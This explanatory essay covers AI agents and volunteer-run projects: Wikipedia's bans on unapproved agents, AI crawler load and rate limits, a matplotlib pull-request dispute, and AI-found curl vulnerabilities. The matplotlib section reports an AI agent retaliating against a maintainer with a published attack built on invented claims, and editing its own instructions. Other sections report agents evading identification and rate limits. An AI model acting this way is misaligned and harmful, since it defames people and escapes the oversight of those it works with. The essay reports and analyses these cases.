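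The main complaint about quality is that models invent sources or cite real ones that don't support the text. These errors take a long time to find because the paragraph looks finished and the reviewer has to open each source. In June 2026, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said that newer models invent less but that the problem was still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). This objection will weaken if models become more accurate. It is unclear how far the objection applied to TomWikiAssist, whose blog described its edits as cited and accurate. The Wikipedian called the article on Long Bets competent, but not good enough to withstand expert scrutiny.

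Some editors want humans to write Wikipedia no matter how good AI models become. Barkeep49, who wrote an early essay on the challenges AI would pose for Wikipedia, told Adair that human authorship is important to Wikipedians and hoped readers would come to see its advantages.

The strongest argument against TomWikiAssist was that it had clearly broken the rule requiring bot approval, which was the basis for its block before the new guideline. Jacobs could fairly say that people don't need permission to fill a gap in Wikipedia, but nobody had reviewed the agent's work before publication, so volunteers who hadn't agreed to check it had to do all the checking. An application would have identified a responsible operator and given other editors a chance to refuse. Without one, editors had to investigate who was behind the account, even though Wikipedia's rules restrict revealing people's identities.

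Requiring approval doesn't stop operators who never apply for it. On March 19, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and connected through home internet addresses that hid its origin. They blocked it too. TomWikiAssist, by contrast, had admitted it was an agent when patrollers raised the issue.

The ban on machine-written article text was still in force on October 22, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026). By then the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia's servers, had found agents on its websites that it believes OpenAI operated. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the foundation said that nobody had sought bot approval for them. The agents also generated heavy traffic by reading pages.

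Nearly all of the agents' edits were tests in sandboxes, practice areas that ordinary readers don't see. English Wikipedia's policy allows unapproved bots to make a very small number of these tests, so whether the agents' tests broke the rule depends on how many there were. A few other edits, which the exception for tests doesn't cover, changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently to make it fetch data from other websites. Muncaster (2026), in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*, quotes the Wikimedia Foundation's technology chief, Selena Deckelmann, on how hard it was to investigate the activity and attribute it to anyone. Deckelmann asked AI companies to make their agents easy for website owners to identify, as Wikipedia has long required of bots.

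## Web crawlers and voluntary politeness

Wikipedia's bot policy mainly concerns programs that edit. Many more programs only read web pages, and for most of the web's history they haven't needed approval. A crawler is a bot that fetches web pages, often by following links between them. Search engines run crawlers to find pages, and AI companies run them to collect training material or look up answers. Every request uses some of a website's computing power and network capacity, which its human readers also need.

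### The first etiquette for robots

In 1993, Martijn Koster ran a web server that crawlers, then usually called robots, visited regularly. In *Guidelines for Robot Writers*, Koster (1993) asked programmers to consider first whether they needed a robot. He asked those who did to give it a name, send a contact address with each request, and watch it run so that they could deal with any trouble it caused.

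Koster's advice on speed was "Walk, don't run". A robot could fetch hundreds of documents a minute, but Koster thought one a minute was much better than one a second, and one every five minutes better still. The robot could visit other servers between requests. Koster also suggested asking administrators when their servers were least busy. The job would take longer, "but what's the rush, it's only a program". This early argument for pacing works well for a robot building an index, but it is weaker when a person is waiting for the program's answer, as users of AI search are.

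Some robots swamped servers with rapid requests, and others reached pages where following a link could cast a vote. In June 1994, most robot programmers on a mailing list agreed on a way for websites to keep robots out. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) describes the method and states that nobody enforces it. A few days after the agreement, Koster (1994) reported in *ANNOUNCE* that most robots in operation already followed the standard or would soon.

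### How robots.txt works

A website's owner puts a text file called robots.txt at the top level of the site, and a polite crawler reads it before fetching anything else. A simple file might look like this:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /search/
Crawl-delay: 30

User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /
```

In the first group of lines, the site's operator asks every crawler that the file doesn't name to stay out of addresses beginning with /search/ and to wait 30 seconds between requests. In the second group, the operator asks ExampleBot to stay away from the whole site.

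The convention became a proposed internet standard in 2022 with *RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues. *RFC 9309* defines the lines that name a crawler and those that allow or disallow addresses. If two rules conflict, the more specific one applies, so a site can close /photos/ but leave /photos/public/ open. Crawlers should not rely on a saved copy of the file for more than 24 hours. If a server error keeps a crawler from reading the file, the crawler must assume the whole site is off limits.

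If the server reports that robots.txt is missing or forbidden, however, the crawler may fetch anything. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) checked 10,000 leading websites in November 2026. It initially overlooked this rule and counted 715 sites as blocking every AI crawler because they had refused access to the file. Correcting the error lowered the share of sites blocking GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, from 25.2% to 16.8%.

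RFC 9309 does not include crawl-delay. It lets crawlers act on extra lines but doesn't require it, so a crawler can ignore the delay and still comply with the standard. Google's crawler has long ignored it. A fixed delay is also crude. At one page every 30 seconds, a crawler fetches 2,880 pages a day and needs almost a year to read a site with a million pages. The delay applies to each crawler separately, so a hundred crawlers that follow it can still send a combined total of more than three requests a second.

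Another informal line, visit-time, gives the hours when crawlers are welcome. Ctrl.blog points out that this doesn't scale, because every site would want its crawlers at night.

### Why the convention lasted

Crawler operators mostly followed robots.txt because they and the websites needed each other. O'Reilly's *The Robot Exclusion Standard*, an appendix to an early book on web programming, explains that many administrators welcomed robots because search engines brought them potential customers. A search engine that overloaded websites risked losing access to pages its users wanted. Illyes's *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol* says robots.txt had been a de facto standard for more than 20 years.

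Competition put early pressure on the convention of polite crawling. In 1997 the journalist Andrew Leonard complained that the fastest robot made the best search engine, which left companies little reason to worry about other people's servers. Croft Press' *Internet Agent Etiquette* reprints the passage. The convention survived because search engines also stood to lose something by ignoring it.

Many AI crawlers give websites much less in return than search crawlers do. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites mid-2025 figures from Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for a large share of websites. Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for each visitor it sent back, compared with 1,700 for OpenAI and 73,000 for Anthropic. These figures compare a search crawler with crawlers that partly collect training data, which isn't meant to send visitors back, but website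 owners miss out on visitors either way. AnswerIndex's figures suggest that owners consider whether a crawler sends visitors back, since only 6.7% of sites block OpenAI's search crawler.

### The load from AI crawlers

AI bots accounted for 13% of web traffic by September 2026, and their visits had risen by more than 60% in a year, according to figures from the data company 51Degrees cited in *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026). Fetches triggered by user requests grew more than fifteenfold during 2025, according to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026).

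In the Wikimedia Foundation's *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) reported that the bandwidth used for downloading images, videos and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots. Bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive requests, so a bot's page view generated, on average, roughly three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's.

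The difference comes from caching. When people request the same article repeatedly, Wikimedia keeps a copy in a data center near them and can serve it using few resources. Requests for rarely read pages have to go to a central data center. People tend to read popular pages, while a crawler reads everything. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) cites a test that supports this explanation. Researchers added AI traffic to a caching system, and the share of requests missing the cache doubled when AI traffic reached 25% of the total.

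Crawler traffic also leaves less capacity for sudden surges in human traffic. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people streamed a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate from Wikimedia's servers. Network traffic doubled, some connections filled up, and pages loaded slowly for some readers for about an hour. Human viewers caused that surge, but bots had already used up some of the spare capacity.

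HaeB, a member of The Signpost's team, replied that the Foundation was partly to blame. Crawlers can download Wikipedia's text in bulk, which puts much less load on the servers, but for over a decade the images had no public bulk download. In a rule announced the day before HaeB's reply, the Foundation asked crawlers to download media at no more than 25 megabits a second. At that speed, one crawler would need almost six years to copy all 144 million files if they averaged 4 megabytes.

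This criticism is fair, because crawlers need a practical way to be polite, but it explains only part of the load. Mueller answered that bots also scraped material already available in bulk, probably because companies prefer one tool that works on every website.

### Who follows robots.txt now

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tested compliance by changing the file on real websites in stages. The researchers began with a permissive file, then asked for a 30-second delay, and later barred most bots entirely. They compared each bot's timing with its earlier behavior, since a bot that visits once an hour would appear to obey the delay even if it hadn't read the file. Bots complied with the delay more often than with the stricter rules, probably because a bot can wait and still get every page, but gets nothing if it accepts a ban.

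Research summarized in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* found that AI search crawlers rarely check robots.txt. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reviews two more favorable studies, one that found moderate compliance by AI bots and another that found major AI crawlers generally respect the file. Some apparent violations come from impostors, because any crawler can claim another's name.

OpenAI's ChatGPT-User is a harder case because it fetches pages at a user's request. Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *ChatGPT-User обошёл robots.txt на 54% проверенных страниц* that it had bypassed robots.txt on 54% of the pages checked on European sites. OpenAI warns in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to this bot, as Southern (2026) explains in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*. A reasonable argument for exempting the bot is that a person could open the same page in a browser.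 But an assistant may open dozens of pages to answer one question, so the exemption can leave a website with much more traffic than its human readers would have produced.

Wikimedia has seen crawlers ignore robots.txt and evade limits. Petrillo and Müller add in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that large companies don't always know what their own crawlers are doing, and that several teams at one company may collect the same data.

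### Wikimedia's limits of 2026

On March 2, 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation announced limits on its APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data. Tweed (2026) wrote in *New global API rate limits* that the aim was to preserve "preferential access for human and mission-oriented traffic". About a third of API requests came from clients that didn't identify themselves.

The first limits, on anonymous requests, took effect on March 12. The Foundation had planned to apply higher limits to identified traffic in early April but postponed them to the last week of the month, according to Wikimedia's *Tech News 2026* (2026). The hourly limits below come from MediaWiki's *Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits* (2026), which warns that they may change.

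| Client | Requests per hour | Time to make a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Identified only by its IP address | 500 | 83 days |
| Web browser, not logged in | 1,000 | 42 days |
| Logged-in bot | 10,000 | 4 days |
| Approved bot, tool on Wikimedia's own hosting service, or client known to the Foundation | "Very high" | No figure published |

Under robots.txt, an honest crawler can be worse off than a dishonest one, because a website can block the honest one by name. Wikimedia's limits reverse this incentive. A crawler with a single IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) can work 20 times as fast if it logs in, which also gives the Foundation an account to contact or block. A bot that editors have approved under the policy described earlier gets an even higher limit.

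A client that exceeds its limit receives an error message, which usually includes how long to wait before retrying. If it doesn't, the client should wait at least five seconds or wait longer after each failure. A well-built crawler can therefore slow down without anyone contacting its operator.

The incentive is much weaker for an operator with many IP addresses. A thousand rented addresses at 500 requests an hour each would allow 500,000 requests an hour, or 50 times the limit for a logged-in bot. In *Epic*, a planning page on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Foundation's public task tracker, engineers acknowledge that such operators can easily bypass limits based on addresses. Strict address limits also hurt people who share an address, such as students on a campus or customers of some internet providers in poorer countries. Lavagetto, one of the Foundation's engineers, wrote on Phabricator in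 April that counting by address favors an operator who controls many addresses over a volunteer with one.

The same plan keeps separate limits on editing, partly so that volunteers can patrol and review the activity. On most Wikimedia projects, people who aren't logged in can make at most eight edits a minute.

### Volunteers caught by the limits

Wikimedia's volunteers rely on many small programs written by other volunteers. One developer objected that the limits could affect tools that moderation depends on, although the Foundation had shown no evidence that homemade bots were causing the load. Adding the recommended login system takes a lot of work. Getting a bot approved can take a month or more of discussion, which is hard to justify for a single analysis of recently reverted edits.

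The Foundation answered that tools on its own hosting service would be exempt whether or not they logged in, and that older login methods would still work with some adjustments. Operators who needed more could ask for an exemption. It also said the pressure on its servers was too great to wait for a better login system, and that it was not asking volunteers to pay for Wikimedia Enterprise, its service for heavy commercial users.

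Piotr Gackowski, who had made more than 100,000 edits a month for three years, reported on March 13 that two tools for describing images had become practically unusable. Kinzler (2026), a Foundation engineer, replied that the tools should work once users logged in, and explained that the problem with community tools is that "we can't distinguish them from commercial scrapers". Kinzler's answer is reasonable for maintained tools, but a volunteer who depends on an abandoned one has to find someone to repair it.

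Many users of OpenRefine, a program for cleaning up data, match their records to Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts, through a separate shared service. When the service began to fail in spring 2026, Magdinier (2026) reports in *Wikidata rate limiting and reconciliation service*, it was unclear who was responsible for maintaining it. Because the service pooled requests from many people, a limit on the service could interrupt all of them.

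The service had faults of its own. A developer reported on Wikimedia Phabricator that it didn't always identify itself, didn't slow down when told to, and disguised the resulting error messages. In *Wikidata reconciliation service changes / Wikimedia rate limits*, another developer offered a fix for the identification problem and suggested moving the service to Wikimedia's exempt hosting.

Exemptions depend on getting an answer from the Foundation. In January 2026, under earlier limits, Wikimedia's servers throttled a website that helps run educational projects on Wikipedia. Its developer improved how the site identified itself, and an engineer granted an exception, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *Wiki Education Dashboard being rate-limited for OAuth login and token fetching* records. The operator of a Wikidata mirror, throttled the same month, complained on Phabricator that they had emailed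 several times without success.

### Blocking, puzzles and signatures

Other websites have stopped relying on politeness. In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default, so they now need the website owner's permission instead of being allowed in unless the owner objects. Default blocking saves small websites from having to identify each new crawler, but it can also block an agent that fetches a single page for one person. *Get In, Decide, Prove* reports that, for newly added websites, one large network now blocks agents by default on pages with advertisements.

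Some websites make each visitor's browser solve a small computational puzzle before showing a page. A person hardly notices a half-second puzzle, but a crawler that has to solve one for each of a million pages needs nearly six days of computing time. Websites usually give a visitor who solves a puzzle a temporary pass, so a crawler that keeps its pass needs much less. Puzzles take longer on old phones and often exclude people who have turned off JavaScript. *Get In, Decide, Prove* cites research showing that such challenges don't reliably stop browsing agents.

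Doing nothing about crawlers can be worse for readers. On a wiki for robotics programmers, one user in Europe waited 83 seconds for a page, up from the usual 2 to 10. An administrator replied in *Wiki.ros.org now even slower in Europe* that crawlers were requesting comparisons between old versions of every page, one after another, and changing IP addresses to avoid the wiki's rate limits. The administrator tightened the limits and pointed to reports of other open-source projects blocking entire countries. Such a block also shuts out ordinary readers in those countries unless they disguise their location.

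Signed requests could let websites make finer distinctions. An operator publishes one of a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the other secret. Its agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature against the published one. An impostor can copy a crawler's name but can't produce its signature without the secret key. *FP-Agent* (2026) cites a system Cloudflare has introduced for recognizing signed agents. The common standard cited in *terms.txt* (2026) was still a draft in September 2026. A signature identifies the operator but doesn't limit how many requests its agent sends, so a website still has to set a rate limit for each operator.

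## AI-written code contributions to open-source projects

Every change an outsider submits to an open-source project needs a reviewer. Reviewers are often volunteers, and a project can't recruit more of them as easily as the owner of a website overloaded by AI crawlers can buy more servers.

Most changes begin with an issue, an entry in the project's public list of bugs and possible improvements. A contributor edits a copy of the code and opens a pull request, which shows which lines would change. Automated tests usually run first. A maintainer, someone with permission to change the project's code, then reads the change, asks for corrections if necessary, and merges the pull request or closes it. If a merged change causes trouble a year later, the maintainers have to deal with it, whether or not the contributor is still around.

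Many projects label some easier issues "good first issue" to attract newcomers. Matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month, is one of them. According to Matplotlib's *Contributing guide*, its good first issues are well documented, don't require deep knowledge of the code, and aren't urgent. The maintainers hope that people who solve one will keep contributing.

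Leaving a small fix for a beginner is an inefficient way to get it done. A maintainer who could make the fix in half an hour might instead spend an hour describing it and another half hour correcting the beginner's attempt. The extra hour is worthwhile only if some beginners learn enough to take on harder work later.

### An agent takes a newcomer's task

In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun took one of these issues. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the same software as TomWikiAssist. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* gives the fullest account of the dispute. It is a series of four blog posts by Scott Shambaugh, the maintainer who turned the agent away.

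Shambaugh had found a way to speed up code that combines lists of numbers, such as the horizontal and vertical positions of points on a chart. The existing function wrote numbers into memory one at a time, alternating between the two lists. The faster method copies each list as a single block and then treats the rows as columns, without moving the numbers again.

The agent's first attempt used a script to replace all 52 uses of the old function across 20 files. Rathbun (2026) recounts in *First Open Source Contribution* that the automated tests failed almost immediately because the replacement didn't work when one input was a table and the other a single list. The agent cut the change to nine replacements in four files, and the tests passed.

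*Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026) later described changes in three files and a benchmark in which the time fell 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. The code would have to run roughly 134,000 times to save one second.

Shambaugh closed the pull request without a technical review. According to Mossdorf in *WTF*, he pointed out that the agent's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and that the issue was for human contributors. Matplotlib's policy already required a person who could show they understood any new code.

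The agent then searched Shambaugh's past contributions and published a 1,100-word attack on him. It accused him of prejudice, claimed he felt threatened by AI, and presented invented details as fact. It also linked to the attack from the closed pull request. In a second post, the agent called this a "counterattack" and listed "research is weaponizable" among its lessons.

Shambaugh replied on the pull request that anyone who disagrees with a decision should first ask for an explanation. He wrote mainly for other agents that might read the page later. In an apology published soon afterward, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026), the agent accepted that maintainers have good reasons to set limits and promised to read projects' policies before contributing. It left the attack online and kept opening pull requests in other projects.

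### What the operator did

The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. Shambaugh published the operator's account, which describes the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told it to find bugs, fix them, open pull requests and blog about the work. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

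The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After people criticized the agent, the operator told it to "act more professional" but kept it running.

The operator also shared the file that set the agent's personality. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it "Don't stand down", but also told it not to be an asshole. Nothing in the file dealt with following a project's own rules. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

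GitHub records show the agent working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. Shambaugh found that it published the attack eight hours into that period. The regular activity is good evidence that software was running the account, but the operator could still have sent the agent a private message. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent. Nobody can check the operator's version of events, because the only public activity logs are GitHub's.

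### Judging the code or its author

The agent's behavior was indefensible, but its complaint contained a serious argument. Faster code benefits matplotlib's users whoever wrote it. Shambaugh had contributed several speed improvements himself, including one of 25%, and the agent objected that the project had accepted his smaller gain but refused its larger one. A rule based on who wrote the code will sometimes exclude good work. The blogger Matt wrote in *Misaligned PRs* that he would probably have accepted the pull request. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, usually in discussions where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog.

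One argument for closing the pull request is that review takes time. Coding agents had brought matplotlib a surge of poor contributions, and somebody has to read code to judge its quality. A good benchmark and passing tests were not enough to show whether the project should merge this change, although it seemed easy to review because it was short and Shambaugh had already worked out the solution. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth having.

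A better argument is that the issue was meant to teach newcomers. Shambaugh had spent longer describing and benchmarking the improvement than it would have taken him to make it. The agent's code did the part he could easily have done himself and left no opportunity for a newcomer to learn from it.

A commenter on Shambaugh's post argued that a human beginner would also have wasted time on the change if the maintainers were going to reject it anyway, and that rejecting it on technical grounds would have avoided the quarrel. The maintainers could have tested the idea more thoroughly before offering it to beginners, but a beginner could have learned from the discussion even if the project had rejected the code.

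The agent also recorded lessons, including a warning to itself about mechanical replacements. Those notes might have improved its next pull request, but Shambaugh had no reason to expect the agent to become a long-term colleague, because its unknown operator could switch it off at any time. It became inactive on GitHub soon after the operator came forward.

The teaching argument would be weaker if agents could eventually maintain projects like matplotlib without help, because training people would then be less valuable. Shambaugh expects matplotlib to need human judgment for a long time, because people have to be able to read its charts. Better code from agents would answer the complaint about quality without weakening the teaching argument.

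### How a reserved task works

Matplotlib reserves its "good first issues" for human newcomers. An agent that defers leaves these issues alone, even if its code would be perfect, and can work on something else.

Speed matters here because matplotlib doesn't assign issues. A contributor claims one by opening a pull request, and maintainers may close duplicates. The guide suggests that an easy issue should take a newcomer a few days at most, but an agent can claim it within minutes after it's posted. Limiting each agent to one pull request wouldn't prevent this, because a different agent could claim each issue.

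The "good first issue" label can also attract the agents it is meant to exclude, because clear instructions and a small, self-contained problem suit an agent as well as a beginner. After its first attempt to contribute to matplotlib, the agent planned to look for more issues with this label to gain experience. Agents need to see that an issue is reserved in order to respect the reservation, so it should appear where they look for work as well as in a separate guide.

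Reserving these issues for newcomers does users little harm because the work can wait. The rule would be a bad idea for a serious security flaw. Even minor improvements could sit unfinished for months if no newcomer wants them. An expiry date would shorten such delays, much as Wikipedia's "in use" notices lapse after two hours, but matplotlib's guide doesn't set one.

Enforcement depends partly on contributors being honest about AI involvement. Shambaugh could identify the agent because its website described it as an AI agent. An agent posing as a student might have received patient help. Matplotlib now asks contributors on its pull-request form whether and how they used AI.

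By June 2026, Matplotlib had a much broader rule that barred agents from opening issues, opening pull requests or commenting anywhere in the project. People may still use AI to understand the code or get ideas, but not to solve problems they couldn't solve without it. Maintainers close any AI-generated pull request for a good first issue, even if a person submits it. Newcomers must also wait for a decision on their first pull request before opening another, so that one person can't fill the queue.

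### How fast contributions are growing

Merged pull requests on GitHub rose from 25 million a month in early 2023 to over 90 million in 2026, and the growth has been speeding up. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) reports a monthly figure of 43.2 million for 2025. These figures don't measure how much code maintainers have to review, because they leave out rejected and unread pull requests, which maintainers complain about most, and include teams' work on their own projects.

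Agents that mark their work account for only part of the total. Amplifying, which tracks pull requests from such agents, published daily averages for six coding agents from May to October 2026. The six together opened about 142,000 pull requests on a weekday and 139,000 on a weekend day, so the volume hardly drops when users stop work. That is a little over 4 million a month, which would be less than 5% of the number of merges even if projects accepted every one. However, the pull request and merge counts may not cover the same projects, and many developers use AI without marking the result.

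GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* attributes the strain to a change in how much effort contributing takes relative to reviewing. Contributors once had to join a mailing list, learn a project's customs and format their changes correctly. That effort filtered out people with little interest, but it also excluded many who could have helped. Pull requests and beginner labels lowered the barrier, and AI has now made contributions almost effortless to produce but no easier to review. GitHub's *Welcome to Maintainer Month* quotes a maintainer who asked how much time to spend on work that its sender had spent no time on.

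### GitHub's controls

Until 2026, a project on GitHub could restrict outsiders only temporarily. GitHub added two permanent settings in February 2026 and a cap on open pull requests in June. All three are optional.

| Control | What it does | What a newcomer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary interaction limit | Stops very new accounts, people who haven't contributed before, or everyone without write access from taking part, for 24 hours to six months | Depends on the level chosen |
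| Disabling pull requests (February 2026) | Hides existing pull requests and prevents new ones | Use other channels, such as issues |
| Restricting pull requests to collaborators (February 2026) | Lets only people with write access open them | Read and comment on them |
| Cap on open pull requests (June 2026) | Limits how many each person without write access can have open at once | Open pull requests up to the cap |

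The February settings suit projects that want no outside code or want it only from a chosen group. GitHub gives the example of a read-only copy of a project kept elsewhere. Restricting pull requests to collaborators would have stopped the agent at matplotlib, but also the beginners the issue was meant for.

The June cap still lets beginners contribute. A pull request that Copilot or another agent opens for a user counts towards that user's limit, so using agents doesn't allow the user any extra pull requests. Drafts, which contributors mark as unfinished, don't count. GitHub's *Limiting interactions in your repository* explains that a project can exempt up to 100 trusted people without giving them permission to change its code.

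The cap on pull requests reduces the advantage of submitting more of them, but it wouldn't have affected the agent at matplotlib, which needed only one. Reserving a task removes the advantage of submitting first.

### Why count open requests instead of daily ones

A cap on open pull requests adjusts to the speed of review. With a cap of three, a contributor can send up to 90 pull requests in a 30-day month if each decision takes a day, but only three if each takes 30 days. A limit of three new pull requests a day would allow 90 in either case.

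Suppose a project can review two outside pull requests a day, and five contributors have agents that always have another change ready. If each contributor may have three pull requests open at a time, the queue never exceeds 15 and the average wait settles at about a week. If each may instead submit three a day, 15 arrive daily and the backlog grows by 13 a day, reaching 390 after 30 days. The limit on open pull requests keeps the queue at 15 even if the maintainers take a two-week holiday.

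The cap has weaknesses. It limits each account but not the number of accounts, so 50 such contributors could still have 150 pull requests open. A contributor can also close an unread pull request and replace it with another, which keeps the queue short but changes what maintainers have to review. A careful contributor may have to stop work because maintainers review slowly, although they can add that person to the exemption list.

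A project's cap also doesn't stop agents that spread their pull requests across many projects, as the Kai Gritun account did. If an agent opens one pull request in each of 300 projects and each takes 20 minutes to review, maintainers spend 100 hours in total. The maintainers of each project see a single contribution from a stranger, much like any beginner's, and only GitHub can easily see the whole pattern.

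GitHub is considering rate limits or signs of trustworthiness that would apply across projects. A strict overall limit could block someone who has a good reason to fix the same bug in hundreds of projects.

### What maintainers report

The published evidence on the June cap is favorable, but it consists of testimonials GitHub chose for its own announcement. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a project for building AI agents, said the cap had "helped us want to review pull requests again" because people could no longer open five or ten poor ones at once. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a program for installing software, said enthusiastic users had been sending many pull requests that needed nearly identical reviews even before AI made the problem worse. Vincent Koc, who works on OpenClaw, said its developers had needed to build their own bots to fight spam.

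No measurements of the cap's effects appear to have been published by early December 2026. GitHub has not reported whether the cap shortened waiting times, reduced backlogs or changed how many newcomers had their work accepted. Tindle's comment suggests that volunteers may spend more time reviewing if they expect to find something worthwhile, a benefit that a count of pull requests would miss.

GitHub also lets maintainers archive unwanted pull requests, which closes and locks them and hides them from everyone except a project's administrators, as Main Branch reports. This makes the list of pull requests easier to use, but someone first has to decide which ones to archive.

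Some projects go further and admit contributors only by invitation. Mitchell Hashimoto's experimental system Vouch requires a trusted maintainer to vouch for contributors before they can take part. An agent's operator would then have to persuade a person before using any review time, but a shy beginner would have to do the same. GitHub acknowledges that restrictions can fall hardest on people making their first contribution in good faith.

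## AI-found security flaws and the people who must fix them

Matplotlib loses at most some faster code when it rejects an agent's pull request, but a project that rejects a report of a real security flaw leaves its users exposed to attack. AI tools now find many such flaws, and the volunteers who review pull requests often have to check and fix them too.

### Report, fix, publish

Most people who look for security flaws follow a procedure called coordinated disclosure. They report a flaw privately to the software's maintainers, give them time to fix it, and publish the details afterwards. The secrecy is meant to keep attackers from learning about the flaw before users can install the fix. Maintainers could still leave users at risk indefinitely, so the finder usually sets a deadline, commonly 90 days, and may publish when it passes even if there is no fix.

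curl, the data-transfer program, has perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, explained how the project handles reports in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). At the time, a team of seven maintainers received three or four reports a week through HackerOne, a website for private security reports. They could dismiss most of them quickly, but some took several people several days to assess.

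A real flaw takes much more work. The team agrees with the reporter on a severity (low, medium, high or critical), writes a fix, and works out which versions of curl have the flaw. It then writes an advisory for users and assigns a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalog that security teams follow.

### False reports and the end of the bounty

curl used to pay between $500 and $10,000 for each real flaw. Before AI, about one report in six described one. By early 2026 it was one in 20 or 30, or 5% at most, according to an account of a talk by Stenberg (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). One report from May 2025 included a convincing record of a debugging session, but the session was fake and the function it named did not exist in curl. In one week that December, curl received twelve reports on HackerOne and confirmed none of them, as Stenberg's newsletter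 of December 20, 2025 records.

Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also banned some reporters, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. curl ended the bounty on February 1, 2026.

AI tools were also finding real problems. During 2025, two researchers sent the curl project lists totaling 809 possible issues found by the tools ZeroPath and Aisle. About 15% of these, or roughly 120, led to fixes, according to Stenberg's newsletter of October 17, 2025. Unlike most people who sent false reports, these researchers kept working with the maintainers.

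### Why accurate reports can take more time

Reports slowed only briefly after curl ended its bounty. In March 2026, they began arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and curl confirmed 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, about the same share as before AI. More of the other reports also described ordinary bugs worth fixing. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) says that nearly every report by then involved AI. The end of the bounty can't explain all of the improvement in quality, because the tools were improving at the same time.

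A rough calculation with invented hours shows why better reports did not reduce the workload. Suppose a false report takes two hours to dismiss and a real flaw takes ten hours to fix and document. If 4% of 100 reports are real, handling them all takes 232 hours. If the number of reports doubles and 15.5% are real, the work takes 648 hours, nearly three times as long, and 31 flaws need fixing instead of four. If all 100 original reports were real, they would take 1,000 hours. For the same number of reports, the workload rises with accuracy whenever fixing a flaw takes longer than rejecting a false report.

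In May 2026, curl was receiving more than one security report a day. Stenberg, one of its maintainers, wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that he spent almost all his time on these reports. His wife had begun to worry about his working hours, and he was concerned about his teammates. Halfway through the release cycle, curl already had twelve confirmed flaws to announce, a record for the project, and by mid-June it had eighteen.

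People often advise Stenberg to ignore anything AI produces. He replied in ["ignore the slop"](#) that the reports are mostly correct and that ignoring a real flaw because a machine found it would leave users vulnerable.

He adds in the same post that the false reports have practically stopped since the spring, but he considers the remaining problem much harder. Rejecting reports also takes time. After curl rejected one report, the person who submitted it appealed to MITRE, which settles disputes over CVE numbers. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times between February and June 2026 before agreeing with curl.

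### A month without reports

curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports on July 1, 2026 and resumed on August 3. The team closed its HackerOne form and ignored reports sent by email, but customers with paid support contracts kept their full service. It also postponed the next release by two weeks, to leave time for whatever had piled up. To anyone worried about an emergency, Stenberg's announcement, *curl summer of bliss* (2026), replied: "Then we get to read about it in August."

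The maintainers felt relieved within days, according to *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026). They took time off, reviewed waiting pull requests and worked on parts of curl they had neglected. Only one report reached Stenberg's private address, and he ignored it. Organizations that assign CVE numbers, including curl, are supposed to respond to some critical flaws within 72 hours, but no such case came up. No company bought a support contract to cover the month. Stenberg took this as a sign that commercial users weren't worried, though some may not have known about the closure.

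Stenberg feared he would get many reports when submissions reopened in August. If people had kept finding flaws at the earlier rate and saved their reports, more than 33 would have been waiting. The first report arrived within 30 minutes of reopening, but only seven came in the first week, and only one described a confirmed flaw, which was of low severity (Stenberg's newsletter, August 8, 2026). Reports were still arriving slowly two weeks later (newsletter, August 23, 2026).

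This natural experiment had no control group, so the reason for the quiet August is uncertain. A general summer lull seems unlikely, because reports to the other projects' security teams that Stenberg belonged to hardly slowed in July. Researchers with AI tools may have turned to other projects, since scanning another one takes little effort. Several researchers may also have found the same flaws, or curl's June release may have fixed many of the easier ones.

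### What the autumn brought

The calm had ended by September 5, when curl had an "extensive queue" of reports, most of them from Aisle, a company that uses AI to search for flaws (Stenberg's newsletter of September 5, 2026). The following week Stenberg cleared the queue, confirming thirteen flaws in all, and then another wave of reports arrived. Some of these reports may have been left over from July, but the published figures don't show when their senders found the flaws. The closure gave the maintainers a rest, but there is no sign that it lowered the number of reports for long.

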